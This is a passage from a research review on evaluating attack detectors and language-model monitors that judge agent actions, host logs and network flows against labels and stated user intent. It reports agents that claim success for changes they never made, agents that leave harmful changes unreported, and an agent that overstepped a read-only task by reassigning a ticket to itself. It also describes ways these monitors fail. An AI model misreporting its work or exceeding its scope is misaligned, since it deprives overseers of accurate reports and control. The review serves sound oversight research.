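As a compromise, Guerra and colleagues label a process malicious only if it lies on a path from the start of the attack to its final damage. They exclude processes that the attack touched but that don't lead to the damage, so flagging them doesn't affect a detector's score. This seems the fairest way to treat cases that can't be settled from the reports. Majorczyk and colleagues similarly propose a separate label for activity related to an attack.

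The choice of labels greatly affects a detector's measured performance. On one OpTC machine, Majorczyk and colleagues found that the detector Flash had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.85 when scored against its developers' labels, but a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.25 against the labels Majorczyk's team made. Even careful labelers differ enough to change the results. On a second machine, another detector's precision was 0.14 against the Majorczyk team's labels and 0.46 against an independent team's.

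The same dispute affects tests of language models. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), which tests a detector built on language models, uses only the nodes named in the reports, and *HIDBench* (2026) also draws on DARPA data. All of these labels record whether behavior was malicious, rather than whether it matched stated intent.

### What the 2026 audit re-ran

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) inspected the released code of nine provenance-based detectors and ran four of them (Flash, MAGIC, ThreaTrace and CAPTAIN). In their clearest test, they kept ThreaTrace's 994 alarms on the DARPA CADETS dataset and changed only the labels and the scoring rule.

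| Labels | Alarms on a labeled node | Precision with credit for neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Strict (from Orthrus) | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

ThreaTrace gets credit for 12,847 detections from 994 alarms because the lenient rule counts a missed node as detected if an alarm is within two links of it. An analyst who read "93.8% precision" would expect about 930 of the 994 alarms to be on labeled nodes, but only seven were.

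An alarm is also more likely to match ThreaTrace's list by chance, because that list covers 3.6% of the nodes and the strict list covers about 0.013%. Compared with random alarms, the same alarms therefore match ThreaTrace's own list about a fifth as often and the strict list about 70 times as often. MAGIC's precision fell from 0.944 with ThreaTrace's labels to 0.0006 with the strict ones, mostly because the strict list is shorter.

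Moon and colleagues also tested whether alarms near an attack are useful. For one detector, 79% of false alarms on the CADETS dataset were within two links of a labeled node, but so were 82% of comparable harmless nodes that had raised no alarm. On THEIA, the figures were 85% and 71%. So many harmless nodes in these graphs are close to an attack that a detector deserves little credit for raising false alarms there.

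The second problem was that test labels were used to choose which results to report. Training produces several saved versions of a detector, and the code for Orthrus and a simpler detector, Velox, picked the version that did best on the test labels. Moon and colleagues used the final version instead, for 40 trained copies of each detector on each of two datasets. They measured attack detection precision, which is 1 if a detector finds every attack with no false alarms. The average score fell by 0.16 to 0.33, although the same detector remained the better one on each dataset. The median drop across 30 configurations was only 0.032, but many of those configurations scored near zero anyway.

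The third was a bug in Velox. Velox is supposed to assess each node by its own attributes, but the bug scaled those attributes by an amount that depended on how many events pointed to the node. In a version given only each node's type, almost all of the score came from this unintended information. Fixing the bug cut that version's average score from 0.22 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.65 to 0.0005 on THEIA.

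The audit shows that a precision figure means little without the label list and the scoring rule, but it doesn't determine which labels are correct.

### Expert labels

People can judge whether an action fits a request, which can't be determined from an attack report. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience decided whether operations were allowed in 200 written contexts. All three agreed on 186, and their kappa was 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two contexts remained unresolved under a stricter reading of who had issued an approval, so even a written policy doesn't always have one answer. Caldwell and colleagues also measured how often their experts agreed, which gives a realistic target for a judge.

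Testers have to decide how much evidence the experts should see. The annotators for *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, saw exactly what the judge being tested would see. This is fair to the judge, but it means the label is the best conclusion from that evidence, which may not be what happened. If the record omits an upload, the annotators and the judge can agree on a wrong answer.

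*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) takes some labels from users' later feedback on coding sessions. The monitor under test never sees this feedback. These labels capture what users objected to, but presumably miss anything they didn't notice.

### Comparing an agent's words with its effects

A snapshot of the system can show whether a particular change happened, whatever the agent's log contains. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses snapshots to test agents on a real Linux system. In each of 117 basic cases, the agent receives a request to do something harmful, such as adding a login key to a protected file. Software inspects the system before and after the conversation, then restores it so that one case can't affect the next.

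Two models then make separate judgments. The first uses the snapshots and the dialogue to judge whether the operation happened, and the snapshots take precedence if the two conflict. The second uses only the instruction and the agent's final reply to judge whether the agent reported completing the task.

Across six models running on the OpenClaw agent platform, the two verdicts disagreed in 8.0% to 10.0% of cases. In 4.6% to 6.0% of all cases, the agent reported success but nothing had changed. In 2.9% to 4.8%, the harmful change happened but the agent didn't report it. Zhang and colleagues describe these last cases as refusals, but their rules also include replies that agree to the task without confirming it is done, so some may be incomplete reports.

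Six students checked 351 cases, with two labeling each case. The snapshot verdict was wrong in 2.0% and the reply verdict in 4.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that 2.0% is too low to explain the disagreements, but an error in either verdict can create a disagreement, so errors could account for up to about 6 percentage points of the disagreement rate. Some of the disagreement is therefore real, but the rate of unreported harmful changes is not clearly above the error rate.

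LITMUS compares what an agent did with what it reported. It doesn't test for mismatch as defined here, because the user asked for the harmful operation. Snapshots could also help test a judge of mismatch, but someone would still have to label what the stated intent allows. Snapshots also show only what the inspection commands check. If a program uploaded a file and then deleted its temporary copy, the snapshots might show no difference.

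### When a model supplies the labels

Labeling by hand is slow, so researchers often have a model label the data and then check a sample. For ActPlane's figures on coding-agent rules, for example, models labeled 2,116 statements and people reviewed 100 of them. Zheng and colleagues report that those 100 labels were correct, but the error rate across all the statements could still be about 3%.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem when the judge and the model that labeled the test cases are the same or similar. Suppose both are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they make the same mistakes, the judge scores 100%. If their mistakes are independent, it scores 82%, because they agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). The judge's true accuracy is 90% in both cases. Reviewing only the disagreements won't reveal shared mistakes, so people also need to check cases where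 the two agree.

*Insights Generator* (2026) compares systems that diagnose problems in agent traces, and its evaluation is circular in another way. One model merges the findings of all the systems into a reference list, and the same model then scores each system against that list. A problem that every system misses never gets onto the list, so no system loses points for missing it.

Using a different model as the labeler helps, but agreement can still be misleading. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with a judge that was deliberately not one of the tested models. Both assessed whether an agent's answer was supported by its tool results, which is a different task from detecting malice or a mismatch with stated intent. They agreed on 77.6% of traces. But the check approved 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would agree about 75% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects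 for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. Moon and colleagues had planned a human review of 39 cases but used language models instead. Two models agreed on 38 of the cases, with a kappa of 0.93. The researchers left the dataset's labels unchanged because the models could share errors or recognize the public dataset. *From Alerts to Intelligence* likewise warns that models may have read the DARPA attack reports in training.

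### Varying the intent and the record separately

A test of whether a judge uses the stated intent should change the intent while keeping the trace identical, and then change the trace while keeping the intent identical. The backup example gives four cases:

| Stated intent | Trace A: archives a project folder and uploads it to the backup host | Trace B: rewrites each source file in place |
|---|---|---|
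| Nightly backup to that host | Match | Mismatch |
| Format the source code | Mismatch | Match |

A judge that ignores the intent gives the same answer for both cases that share a trace, so it gets exactly two of the four cases in a set right. A judge that ignores the trace also gets two right. Only a judge that uses both can get all four right, so the share of sets with all four verdicts correct is a better score than the share of correct verdicts. If trace A includes a program called nightly_backup, the judge could match that name to the stated intent without checking what the program did, so some traces should differ only in the destination address.

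Several benchmarks for agents use part of this design, and *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) calls such pairing an established approach. In *SudoBench* (2026), the user's request and the document stay the same across conditions, but a header shows whether the system has verified the document's author, which determines whether the agent should follow the document's instructions. *The Agent Knew* (2026) runs 24 tasks in pairs of simulated worlds that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives credit only if the agent completes the permitted action and doesn't carry out the forbidden one. These benchmarks measure how agents behave rather than how well a judge reads a fixed record, because the agent acts again under each condition and the trace changes along with the permission.

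*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) comes closer, because it tests a monitor on 24 authorized actions and 24 matching unauthorized ones. When outside text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 4 of the authorized actions and 21 of the unauthorized ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user, the monitor flagged all 48 actions, so it had 100% recall and 50% accuracy but judged no pair correctly.

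*Same Operation, Different Permission* applies a similar idea to guardrails (models that approve or block actions), but it varies permissions and doesn't use telemetry. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* addresses the other half of the design by including software changes that depart from documented behavior but pass the existing tests.

A search of preprints found no study that applies the full design to system calls, audit logs or network flows, though a single search could have missed one. Building such a test would take fairly little effort, because testers could record each trace once and pair it with many stated purposes. Most of that effort would go into getting people to agree on the borderline pairs.

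## How accurately do models read host and network records?

Researchers have mostly tested language models on host and network records by asking whether activity is malicious, without supplying a stated intent. On easier logs, models raise few false alarms but can still miss most of an attack. On noisier logs, most of their alarms are false. Telling models what is normal on a machine seems to help.

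### How HIDBench prepares the logs

*HIDBench* tests nine models on nine sets of host logs. Six come from DARPA exercises in 2018 (E3) and 2019 (E5), where recording systems called CADETS, THEIA and TRACE collected the data. The other three, HW17, HW20 and WIN10, are much smaller and come from NodLink, a simulated company network.

Each test has four stages:

1. Software cuts a window from the log around a known attack. If the attack lasted an hour, the window also covers the hour before it and the hour after it.
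2. The model reads the command lines in the window and picks out those that look like part of an attack.
3. Software finds the processes, files and addresses connected to those commands in the provenance graph. It shuffles them before writing them out as text, because their order could bias the model.
4. The model reads this text, describes the attack, and lists the processes, files and addresses involved.

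By default, the model answers three times and the majority answer is used. In one E3 CADETS case, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly passed over scheduled jobs, mail delivery and ordinary logins, and singled out a process with the random-looking name vUgefal. The web server had written vUgefal to a temporary folder, and vUgefal then read the machine's password file.

### Results by dataset and model

The table gives averages over the nine models, calculated from HIDBench's scores for each model.

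| Dataset | Events | Malicious | Average precision | Average Matthews coefficient | Best Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 39,198 | 52 | 0.715 | 0.475 | 0.602 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| E3 THEIA | 121,263 | 64 | 0.781 | 0.229 | 0.283 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| E3 TRACE | 106,395 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.980 (four models) |
| E5 CADETS | 83,323 | 18 | 0.129 | 0.179 | 0.404 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
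| E5 THEIA | 112,741 | 56 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.122 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| E5 TRACE | 61,892 | 3 | 0.248 | 0.490 | 0.707 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| HW17 | 481 | 16 | 0.509 | 0.458 | 0.665 (GPT-5.2) |
| HW20 | 1,217 | 43 | 0.735 | 0.570 | 0.739 (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| WIN10 | 2,411 | 136 | 0.723 | 0.268 | 0.373 (GPT-4.1) |

Some of these averages differ from those in HIDBench's text. The text gives an average precision of 0.614 for E5, but the individual scores average 0.150 across the three E5 sets. It gives 0.237 for E5 CADETS, where the scores average 0.129, and 0.839 for E3 CADETS, where they average 0.715. Its averages for the Matthews coefficient match the individual scores, so the mistake is probably in the precision averages. With the corrected figures, average precision falls from about 0.83 on E3 to 0.15 on E5, a much steeper drop than the text's averages show.

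Claude Opus 4.6 had the best or joint-best score on all six DARPA sets and the best average over all nine sets (0.51). GPT-5.2 came next with 0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4 was last with 0.29. No model did well on E5 THEIA, where even Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in about four of every five alarms.

The scores on E5 TRACE imply that every model found all three malicious events, but that Claude Opus 4.6 raised 3 false alarms, GPT-5.2 raised 6 and each of the others raised 12.

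### Perfect precision with most of the attack missed

On E3 THEIA, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 1.000 but a Matthews coefficient of only 0.250. Both are correct, because precision ignores missed attacks. When harmless events vastly outnumber malicious ones, the Matthews formula simplifies to roughly

Matthews coefficient ≈ √(precision × recall).

When precision is perfect, the coefficient is about the square root of recall. GPT-4.1's coefficient of 0.250 therefore implies a recall of 0.0625, which means it correctly flagged 4 of the 64 malicious events, missed the other 60, and raised no false alarms. The other models did about as badly, finding three to six events each.

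Four correct alarms could still alert an analyst to the attack, but they would not be enough to identify which files to remove or which accounts to reset.

The near-perfect scores on E3 TRACE are less impressive than they look. If there were only four malicious events, a model that found at least one and raised no false alarms could score 0.5, 0.71, 0.87 or 1, but not 0.98. *From Alerts to Intelligence*, by some of the same researchers, reports 756 malicious items for E3 TRACE, and the scores fit that total. Eight models would then have found 725 or 726 items, while Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.073, would have found 4. In that paper's evaluation, once a model names a malicious program, every item with the same name counts as flagged. If HIDBench does the same, one program name could explain almost the whole gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and the rest.

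Results on HW17, which has 16 malicious events, show the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 10 events, of which 7 were malicious. GPT-5.2 flagged 23, of which 13 were malicious, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35, of which 14 were malicious. HIDBench classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as over-sensitive, partly because it flagged 4.5% of the harmless events in this set, or 21 events. That rate may be acceptable when investigating a known attack, since the model found twice as many malicious events as Claude Opus 4.6, but it would be unusable for monitoring a whole network.

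### Voting and self-reflection

With one answer per case, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 performed close to chance. A majority vote over three answers raised their scores to a competitive level, and using five or seven answers added almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 was stable with one answer. Voting helps when a model's mistakes vary between answers, but it can't remove mistakes the model makes consistently.

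HIDBench also tested having models review their own answers, either before or after the vote. The effects on E3 CADETS were inconsistent. GPT-5.2's Matthews coefficient rose from 0.510 to 0.675 with review before the vote, but fell to 0.476 with review after it. DeepSeek V3.2 did best with review after the vote, which raised its coefficient from 0.428 to 0.553. Claude's coefficient fell in both cases, although its precision rose slightly. These results come from one dataset with a few dozen malicious items, so some of the differences may be noise. Anyone who wants to use self-review would have to test it on the model they plan to use.

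### Limits of HIDBench

HIDBench used attack reports to choose its time windows, so every window contains an attack. In practice, nobody knows in advance which hours to examine, and most hours contain no attack. HIDBench therefore doesn't measure how often a model would report an attack during a period without one. Its false-alarm rates may also be too low, since a model that can attribute suspicious events to a real attack may be less inclined to flag harmless ones.

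The second stage is better at detecting attacks that leave readable commands. HIDBench uses command lines because events such as a network connection recorded only as an address and a flow type are harder for models to classify. If an attack leaves no suspicious command, the later stages have no starting point.

The models may also have seen these attacks in training. The team removed dataset names from the prompts, found no sign of memorized answers, and argues that the poor results on E5 suggest reasoning rather than recall. The E5 results are weak evidence, because a model could remember one exercise better than the other. The logs also still contain distinctive names, such as vUgefal, that appear in published papers.

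HIDBench's prompt describes the environment in which the logs were recorded, but not what any program on the machine is for. In one E3 CADETS attack, DeepSeek correctly identified a compromised web server but also flagged ordinary configuration files and parts of the mail system, mainly because they were active at the same time. A statement of what the mail system was supposed to do might have prevented some of these errors, but HIDBench doesn't test this.

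### Investigating alerts with AuditBench

AuditBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, has 51 scenarios. In 15 of them, the logs contain no attack, and five of those 15 are built around false alarms from the detector Velox. The researchers staged 25 of the 51 scenarios on Linux and Windows machines and took the other 26 from DARPA's OpTC exercise.

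AuditBench has four tasks. In triage, the model decides whether a log shows a real attack. In each of the other three, it looks for one kind of attacker behavior: moving to another machine (lateral movement), setting up a way to keep access (persistence), or copying sensitive data out (exfiltration). AuditBench splits each log into 400-line chunks, and the model judges each chunk separately. Only a verdict of "high" suspicion counts as an alarm.

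The table combines the staged and OpTC scenarios. Each cell gives the number of attacks found, then the number of false alarms. In triage, the false alarms are out of 166 harmless chunks.

| Model | Triage | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10; 15 | 2 of 24; 3 | 5 of 9; 3 | 7 of 7; 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10; 12 | 5 of 24; 12 | 7 of 9; 8 | 5 of 7; 4 |
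| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10; 24 | 5 of 24; 19 | 4 of 9; 18 | 3 of 7; 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10; 133 | 12 of 24; 41 | 7 of 9; 25 | 7 of 7; 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10; 134 | 11 of 24; 45 | 8 of 9; 42 | 7 of 7; 37 |

The two Gemini models had perfect recall in triage, but they also flagged about 80% of the harmless chunks. Their recall is weak evidence that they can detect attacks, because AuditBench counts an attack as found if the model flags any chunk of the attack's log, even a harmless one. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would find all ten attacks about four times in five.

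GPT-5 did much better, flagging 9% of the harmless chunks, but that would still be too many for continuous monitoring. Its 12 false alarms on the OpTC data came from less than seven minutes of activity on single machines, or about one every 33 seconds. Some of this activity was difficult by design, since Velox had already misclassified it. AuditBench assumes an earlier detector has chosen which logs the model reads, so these rates apply to triage, not to reading every log.

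Exfiltration was the easiest to detect and lateral movement the hardest. GPT-5 found all 7 cases of exfiltration, with 3 false alarms, but only 2 of 24 cases of lateral movement. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. All five models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the differences between tasks may outlast the scores.

Results from AuditBench and HIDBench seem to conflict on whether models are too cautious or too suspicious. The setup may explain part of the difference. HIDBench has models produce one list of malicious items from a window and takes a vote, while AuditBench requires a separate verdict on every chunk, which creates more chances for false alarms. The benchmarks also tested different sets of models, but both included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised very few false alarms on E3.

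### Format, prompts and suspicious names

Changing the log format can reverse the ranking of models in AuditBench. Eight triage scenarios are available both as raw logs and in a shorter form taken from a provenance graph. On these, GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 1.00 with raw logs and 0 with the shorter form, while Llama 4 Maverick had 0.80 with raw logs and 1.00 with the shorter form. Only three of the eight scenarios contain attacks, so one or two verdicts can change a model's F1 by a large amount.

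Accuracy also depends on the prompt. A second version of AuditBench's prompts describes the attacker behavior in more detail and names common sources of false alarms, such as temporary files. It raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 0.12 to 0.58 on persistence and from 0.12 to 0.62 on exfiltration. On triage, where the researchers had found nothing to clarify, it improved Llama 4 Maverick's results but worsened Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The researchers wrote this version after studying false alarms from some of the benchmark's own scenarios, so part of the gain may not carry over to other logs.

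Most false alarms came from only one or two of the five models. At least four models shared only 19 of them, and in 18 of those the models relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. GPT-5 mini treated the name of a harmless script, login_keys_64bit.bat, as a sign of password theft. Another false alarm involved a scheduled task called clear_logs. Such names are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an administrator could have good reasons to clear old logs, and a stated intent might settle such cases.

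AuditBench suggests combining several models, since their errors rarely overlap. Requiring the models to agree would remove many false alarms, but it would also discard any attack that only one model detected.

When the models found an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate, with average scores between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5 on the four tasks. The scores came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test. Two people also rated 30 explanations, and nearly all of Gemini's ratings were within one point of the ratings they agreed on. The scores don't cover false alarms, where a fluent explanation could mislead an analyst.

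### Network flows

Network flows contain mostly numbers and few meaningful names, so they give a model much less to interpret than host logs do. In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether small language models could classify flows without any training on the task. They used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of harmless and malicious flows, and asked the models only whether each flow was an attack.

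They first turned each flow into a short text giving its protocol, service, duration, packet rate, ratio of bytes sent to bytes received, and timing details. They then added six yes-or-no flags for patterns that analysts consider suspicious:

- much more traffic in one direction than the other
- a high packet rate
- unusual time-to-live values, which limit how many network hops a packet can make
- implausible connection timings
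- a rare service or connection state
- a short burst of activity

The model had to return a verdict and a probability of attack in a fixed format. Rehman and colleagues compared prompts with almost no guidance, prompts with written rules, and prompts with one or two solved examples. For some runs, they also chose the probability threshold that gave the best F1 on a small separate sample. This step, which they call calibration, only moves the cutoff between the two verdicts and doesn't make the stated probabilities more accurate.

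Without guidance, models often gave the same answer for every flow, and written rules alone did not reliably fix this. The best result came from Qwen 2.5-7B, using both rules and flags on 200 flows. It caught 87 of 102 attacks but also called 28 of 98 harmless flows attacks. At these rates, if one flow in 1,000 were malicious, only about 3 in every 1,000 alarms would be real.

Results were worse on larger samples:

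| Flows tested | Setup | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7B model, rules and flags | 78.5% | 0.757 | 0.853 | 0.802 |
| 1,000 | 3B model, examples, flags and tuned threshold | 69.6% | 0.707 | 0.659 | 0.682 |
| 2,000 | 7B model, flags, no tuned threshold | 50.4% | 0.586 | 0.344 | 0.433 |
| 1,700 | Tuned threshold of about 0.15 | 55.9% | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.694 |

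The model, prompt and threshold changed along with the sample size, and any of these could have caused the drop. Rehman and colleagues describe it as sensitivity to scale, but the sample size is probably not the cause, because the model judges each flow separately and testing more flows shouldn't make it worse at judging any one of them. Chance alone can't easily explain the drop either, since the margin of error on the 200-flow result is only about six percentage points.

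The tuned threshold in the last row also helped less than the F1 suggests. The model caught all 849 attacks but flagged 750 of 851 harmless flows. Flagging every flow would have given an F1 of 0.666, only slightly below the model's 0.694.

Boosted trees, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, reached 95.3% accuracy with a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.953. They ran ten to a hundred times faster than the language models. The trees had one advantage in this comparison, because they were trained on 175,341 labeled flows from the same dataset, while the language models had seen at most a couple of examples. An organization with good labeled data has little reason to prefer the language models tested here. However, these were small, compressed models, so the results don't show how well current large models would do.

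### Adding information about normal behavior

A model reading logs from an unfamiliar machine has to guess what is routine there. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) found wrong guesses in reports from OCR-APT, an earlier system that uses a model to write up suspected attacks. The reports described vmstat, a routine tool for monitoring memory, as an attacker's reconnaissance, and a routine backup of package data as an attempt to gain higher privileges.

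The paper's own system, ANCHOR, first uses a conventional anomaly detector to select suspicious periods. For each process in those periods, the model receives the process's actions, similar actions from attack-free days, and a list of high-risk file accesses. It also receives earlier findings from the same case, but only those it judged highly suspicious, so that doubtful verdicts don't influence later ones. If the model judges a process merely suspicious, ANCHOR looks up how each file, program and address involved normally behaves and queries the model again. In this second round, the model correctly judged vmstat harmless.

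Zheng and colleagues measured how much records of normal behavior and a memory of earlier findings helped the model on E3 CADETS, where the attack reports name 16 indicators (files, processes or addresses tied to the attack). The extra information raised the number of indicators in the model's report from 7 to 14, and the number assigned to the correct stage of the attack from 2 to 6. Adding normal interactions between processes and with the network produced the largest single increase in the number found.

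ANCHOR found 14 indicators with either DeepSeek V4 Flash or the older GPT-4o-mini, so the extra information may matter more than the choice between these two models. It did much worse on logs from Android devices, finding 3 of 14 indicators in one set and 7 of 18 in another. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to sparse information about normal behavior and to short-lived app files. Their measures count only the real indicators in a report, not harmless items wrongly included, so they don't show how much the extra information reduces false alarms overall.

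SHIELD, the system in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, records normal behavior more simply, by counting how often each command used each file during an attack-free period. When the same command appears near suspicious activity, SHIELD adds those counts to the prompt. In the paper's tests, removing the counts sharply increased false alarms and lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient, especially on the E3 THEIA dataset.

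SHIELD found 68 of 123 malicious items on E3 THEIA and raised only 3 false alarms. Of the 55 items it missed, 50 shared one command, /home/admin/profile, which the log recorded without further detail. Recognizing that command would have raised recall from 55% to 96%, so a small difference in what a model recognizes can change its score greatly. This may also help explain why Llama 3.3-70B reached a coefficient of only 0.191 in SHIELD, while three models designed for step-by-step reasoning reached 0.70 to 0.73.

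The benefit of SHIELD's approach may depend on the data. HIDBench includes the same NodLink logs but, unlike SHIELD, gives its models no record of normal behavior. SHIELD, using DeepSeek-R1, had a much higher Matthews coefficient on HW17 than DeepSeek V3.2 had in HIDBench (0.610 against 0.300), but SHIELD's score was slightly lower on HW20 (0.666 against 0.697) and WIN10 (0.266 against 0.305). The comparison is rough because the models and other processing steps also differ.

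OMNISEC, introduced by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, retrieves examples of both harmless and malicious behavior. It selects unfamiliar items from the provenance graph and the rarest chains of events around them. It then searches its database for similar chains, some from the organization's normal activity and some from published reports of attacks, and gives the closest matches to the model.

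Across six periods from the DARPA exercises, OMNISEC found 300 of 321 malicious items and raised 15 false alarms. Thirteen of the false alarms came from one period, in which OMNISEC correctly flagged a malicious login process but then added harmless items connected to it. These are strong results for gpt-3.5-turbo, which is older than any model in HIDBench. However, they reflect the whole system, which discards familiar items before the model sees them and afterwards keeps only anomalies that connect to form an attack. They don't isolate the gain from retrieval. Cheng and colleagues also labeled the malicious items themselves, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in HIDBench.

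All three systems take their information about normal behavior mainly from past activity, so they share the weaknesses of anomaly detectors. On the first night of a legitimate backup, ANCHOR might have no record of the destination. If the model found the upload suspicious, ANCHOR's rules would then raise the verdict to highly suspicious without querying the model again. Analysts can add the backup to the records only after the false alarm. Zheng and colleagues also have to assume that no attack took place on the days they used to record normal behavior.

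## How much does it help to tell the judge the stated intent?

A stated intent can settle cases that past activity can't. For example, an upload on the first night of a legitimate backup might look suspicious against ANCHOR's records, but the stated intent "nightly backup to that host" explains it. Researchers have tested this benefit on AI agents' tool calls and on program code, but hardly at all on telemetry. In most of these tests, the judge decides whether behavior matches the stated intent, not whether it is malicious.

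### ScopeJudge's five levels of context

ScopeJudge gives the clearest measurement because it scores the same judges with and without the user's request. Caldwell and colleagues ran agents built on five models on the ScopeBench tasks. They sampled 100 sessions of 6 to 170 tool calls each and kept violations at their natural rate, 7.7% of 4,897 calls.

In an example modeled on one of these sessions, the user asks for a read-only review of a support desk and forbids changing who owns a ticket. The agent finds an internal address for reassigning tickets in the site's documentation and uses it to try to assign a hidden ticket to its own account. Because the address is in the site's documentation, only the user's message makes this call a violation.

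Five professional penetration testers labeled every call, and the majority label was treated as correct. They saw the whole session up to that call, including the agent's reasoning. They were unanimous on 88.1% of calls, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.64. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the other four, F1 averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. A judge with an F1 near 0.78 would therefore be about as good as an expert.

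Every judge received a fixed policy and the proposed call, along with one of five amounts of context:

- **Static policy:** nothing more.
- **Intent:** the user's latest message, with the goal and limits of the job.
- **Intent plus tool calls:** the message and the agent's earlier calls, without their outputs.
- **Intent plus summarized outputs:** the same, with a summary of each output by the judge's own model.
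- **Full:** the complete transcript, including original outputs and the agent's reasoning.

The best of the eight judges was GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. Its results at each level were:

| Context | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static policy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | $0.79 |
| Intent | 0.403 | 0.788 | 0.533 | $1.38 |
| Intent plus tool calls | 0.501 | 0.872 | 0.637 | $3.22 |
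| Intent plus summarized outputs | 0.507 | 0.863 | 0.639 | $4.81 |
| Full | 0.529 | 0.862 | 0.656 | $6.01 |

The request made a large difference to all eight judges, but they differed in how much further context helped:

| Judge | Recall without the request | Recall with the request alone | Best F1 | Context for best F1 | Cost per 1,000 calls at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.000 | 0.788 | 0.656 | Full | $6.01 |
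| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.016 | 0.942 | 0.595 | Full | $17.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.003 | 0.801 | 0.566 | Summarized outputs | $2.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.808 | 0.553 | Intent | $2.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.249 | 0.865 | 0.498 | Intent | $1.15 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.005 | 0.599 | 0.472 | Full | $9.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.045 | 0.907 | 0.433 | Intent | $1.84 |
| Trinity Large | 0.005 | 0.872 | 0.422 | Intent | $0.76 |

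The prompt partly explains the near-zero recall without the request. The fixed policy tells the judge to reject calls that the user's request excludes, so a judge that doesn't see the request has little to enforce. It would probably catch more if the policy itself contained more prohibitions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the opposite error. In auto mode, a judge approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Under the judge's prompt, anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried a version of the judge that saw only the tool calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A judge that can't see the user's request seems to fall back on whatever default its prompt sets.

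More context sometimes makes a judge worse. Four of the eight judges in ScopeJudge did best when they saw only the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 0.81 to 0.43 when it also saw the agent's earlier calls, although its precision rose from 0.42 to 0.58. Anthropic's judge, which ran on the same model, got worse at catching agents that overstepped when it also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic's explanation is that long transcripts are harder to read and that the agent's own account influences the verdict. The second reason can't explain the drop in ScopeJudge, because the earlier calls came without the agent's commentary. Longer transcripts can also include text that an attacker controls, a risk that ScopeJudge doesn't test.

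GLM-5.2's best F1 is slightly above that of the lowest-scoring human tester but 0.12 below the testers' average. Almost half its alarms were false, even on tasks designed to produce violations. Its false-positive rate works out to about 6.5%, so if one call in 1,000 were a violation, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences between judges may be noise. They also removed the request but did not run a crossed test, which would replace it with a different one.

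### Published descriptions of skills and tools

Unlike a user's request, which covers one job, a developer's description has to cover every use of a tool. Wu and colleagues applied a method they call behavioral integrity verification to the OpenClaw registry. It compares D, the set of capabilities a skill declares, with A, the set in its code and instructions. A \ D contains the undeclared capabilities, and D \ A contains the declared capabilities that are unused.

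Parsers read the structured fields and the code, and a model reads the prose. The model has to quote a passage from the source for every capability it reports, and software discards any claim whose quotation doesn't appear there. This check removed 5.7% of the model's claims.

The study's figure of 80% for skills with a deviation leaves out deviations that didn't fit any of the study's clusters. With those included and each skill counted separately, the share is 91.0%. Two people checked 150 deviations, and in the 122 cases where both could decide, the evidence supported the claimed capability 88% to 98% of the time. This check doesn't cover the 28.7% of deviations that rest on prose alone. The method also records that a skill uses the network but not which host it contacts, so it couldn't detect a backup going to the wrong host.

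*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol standard. Its checker, DCIChecker, collects a tool's main function and the functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and asks a model to compare this code with the tool's description. It found inconsistencies in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

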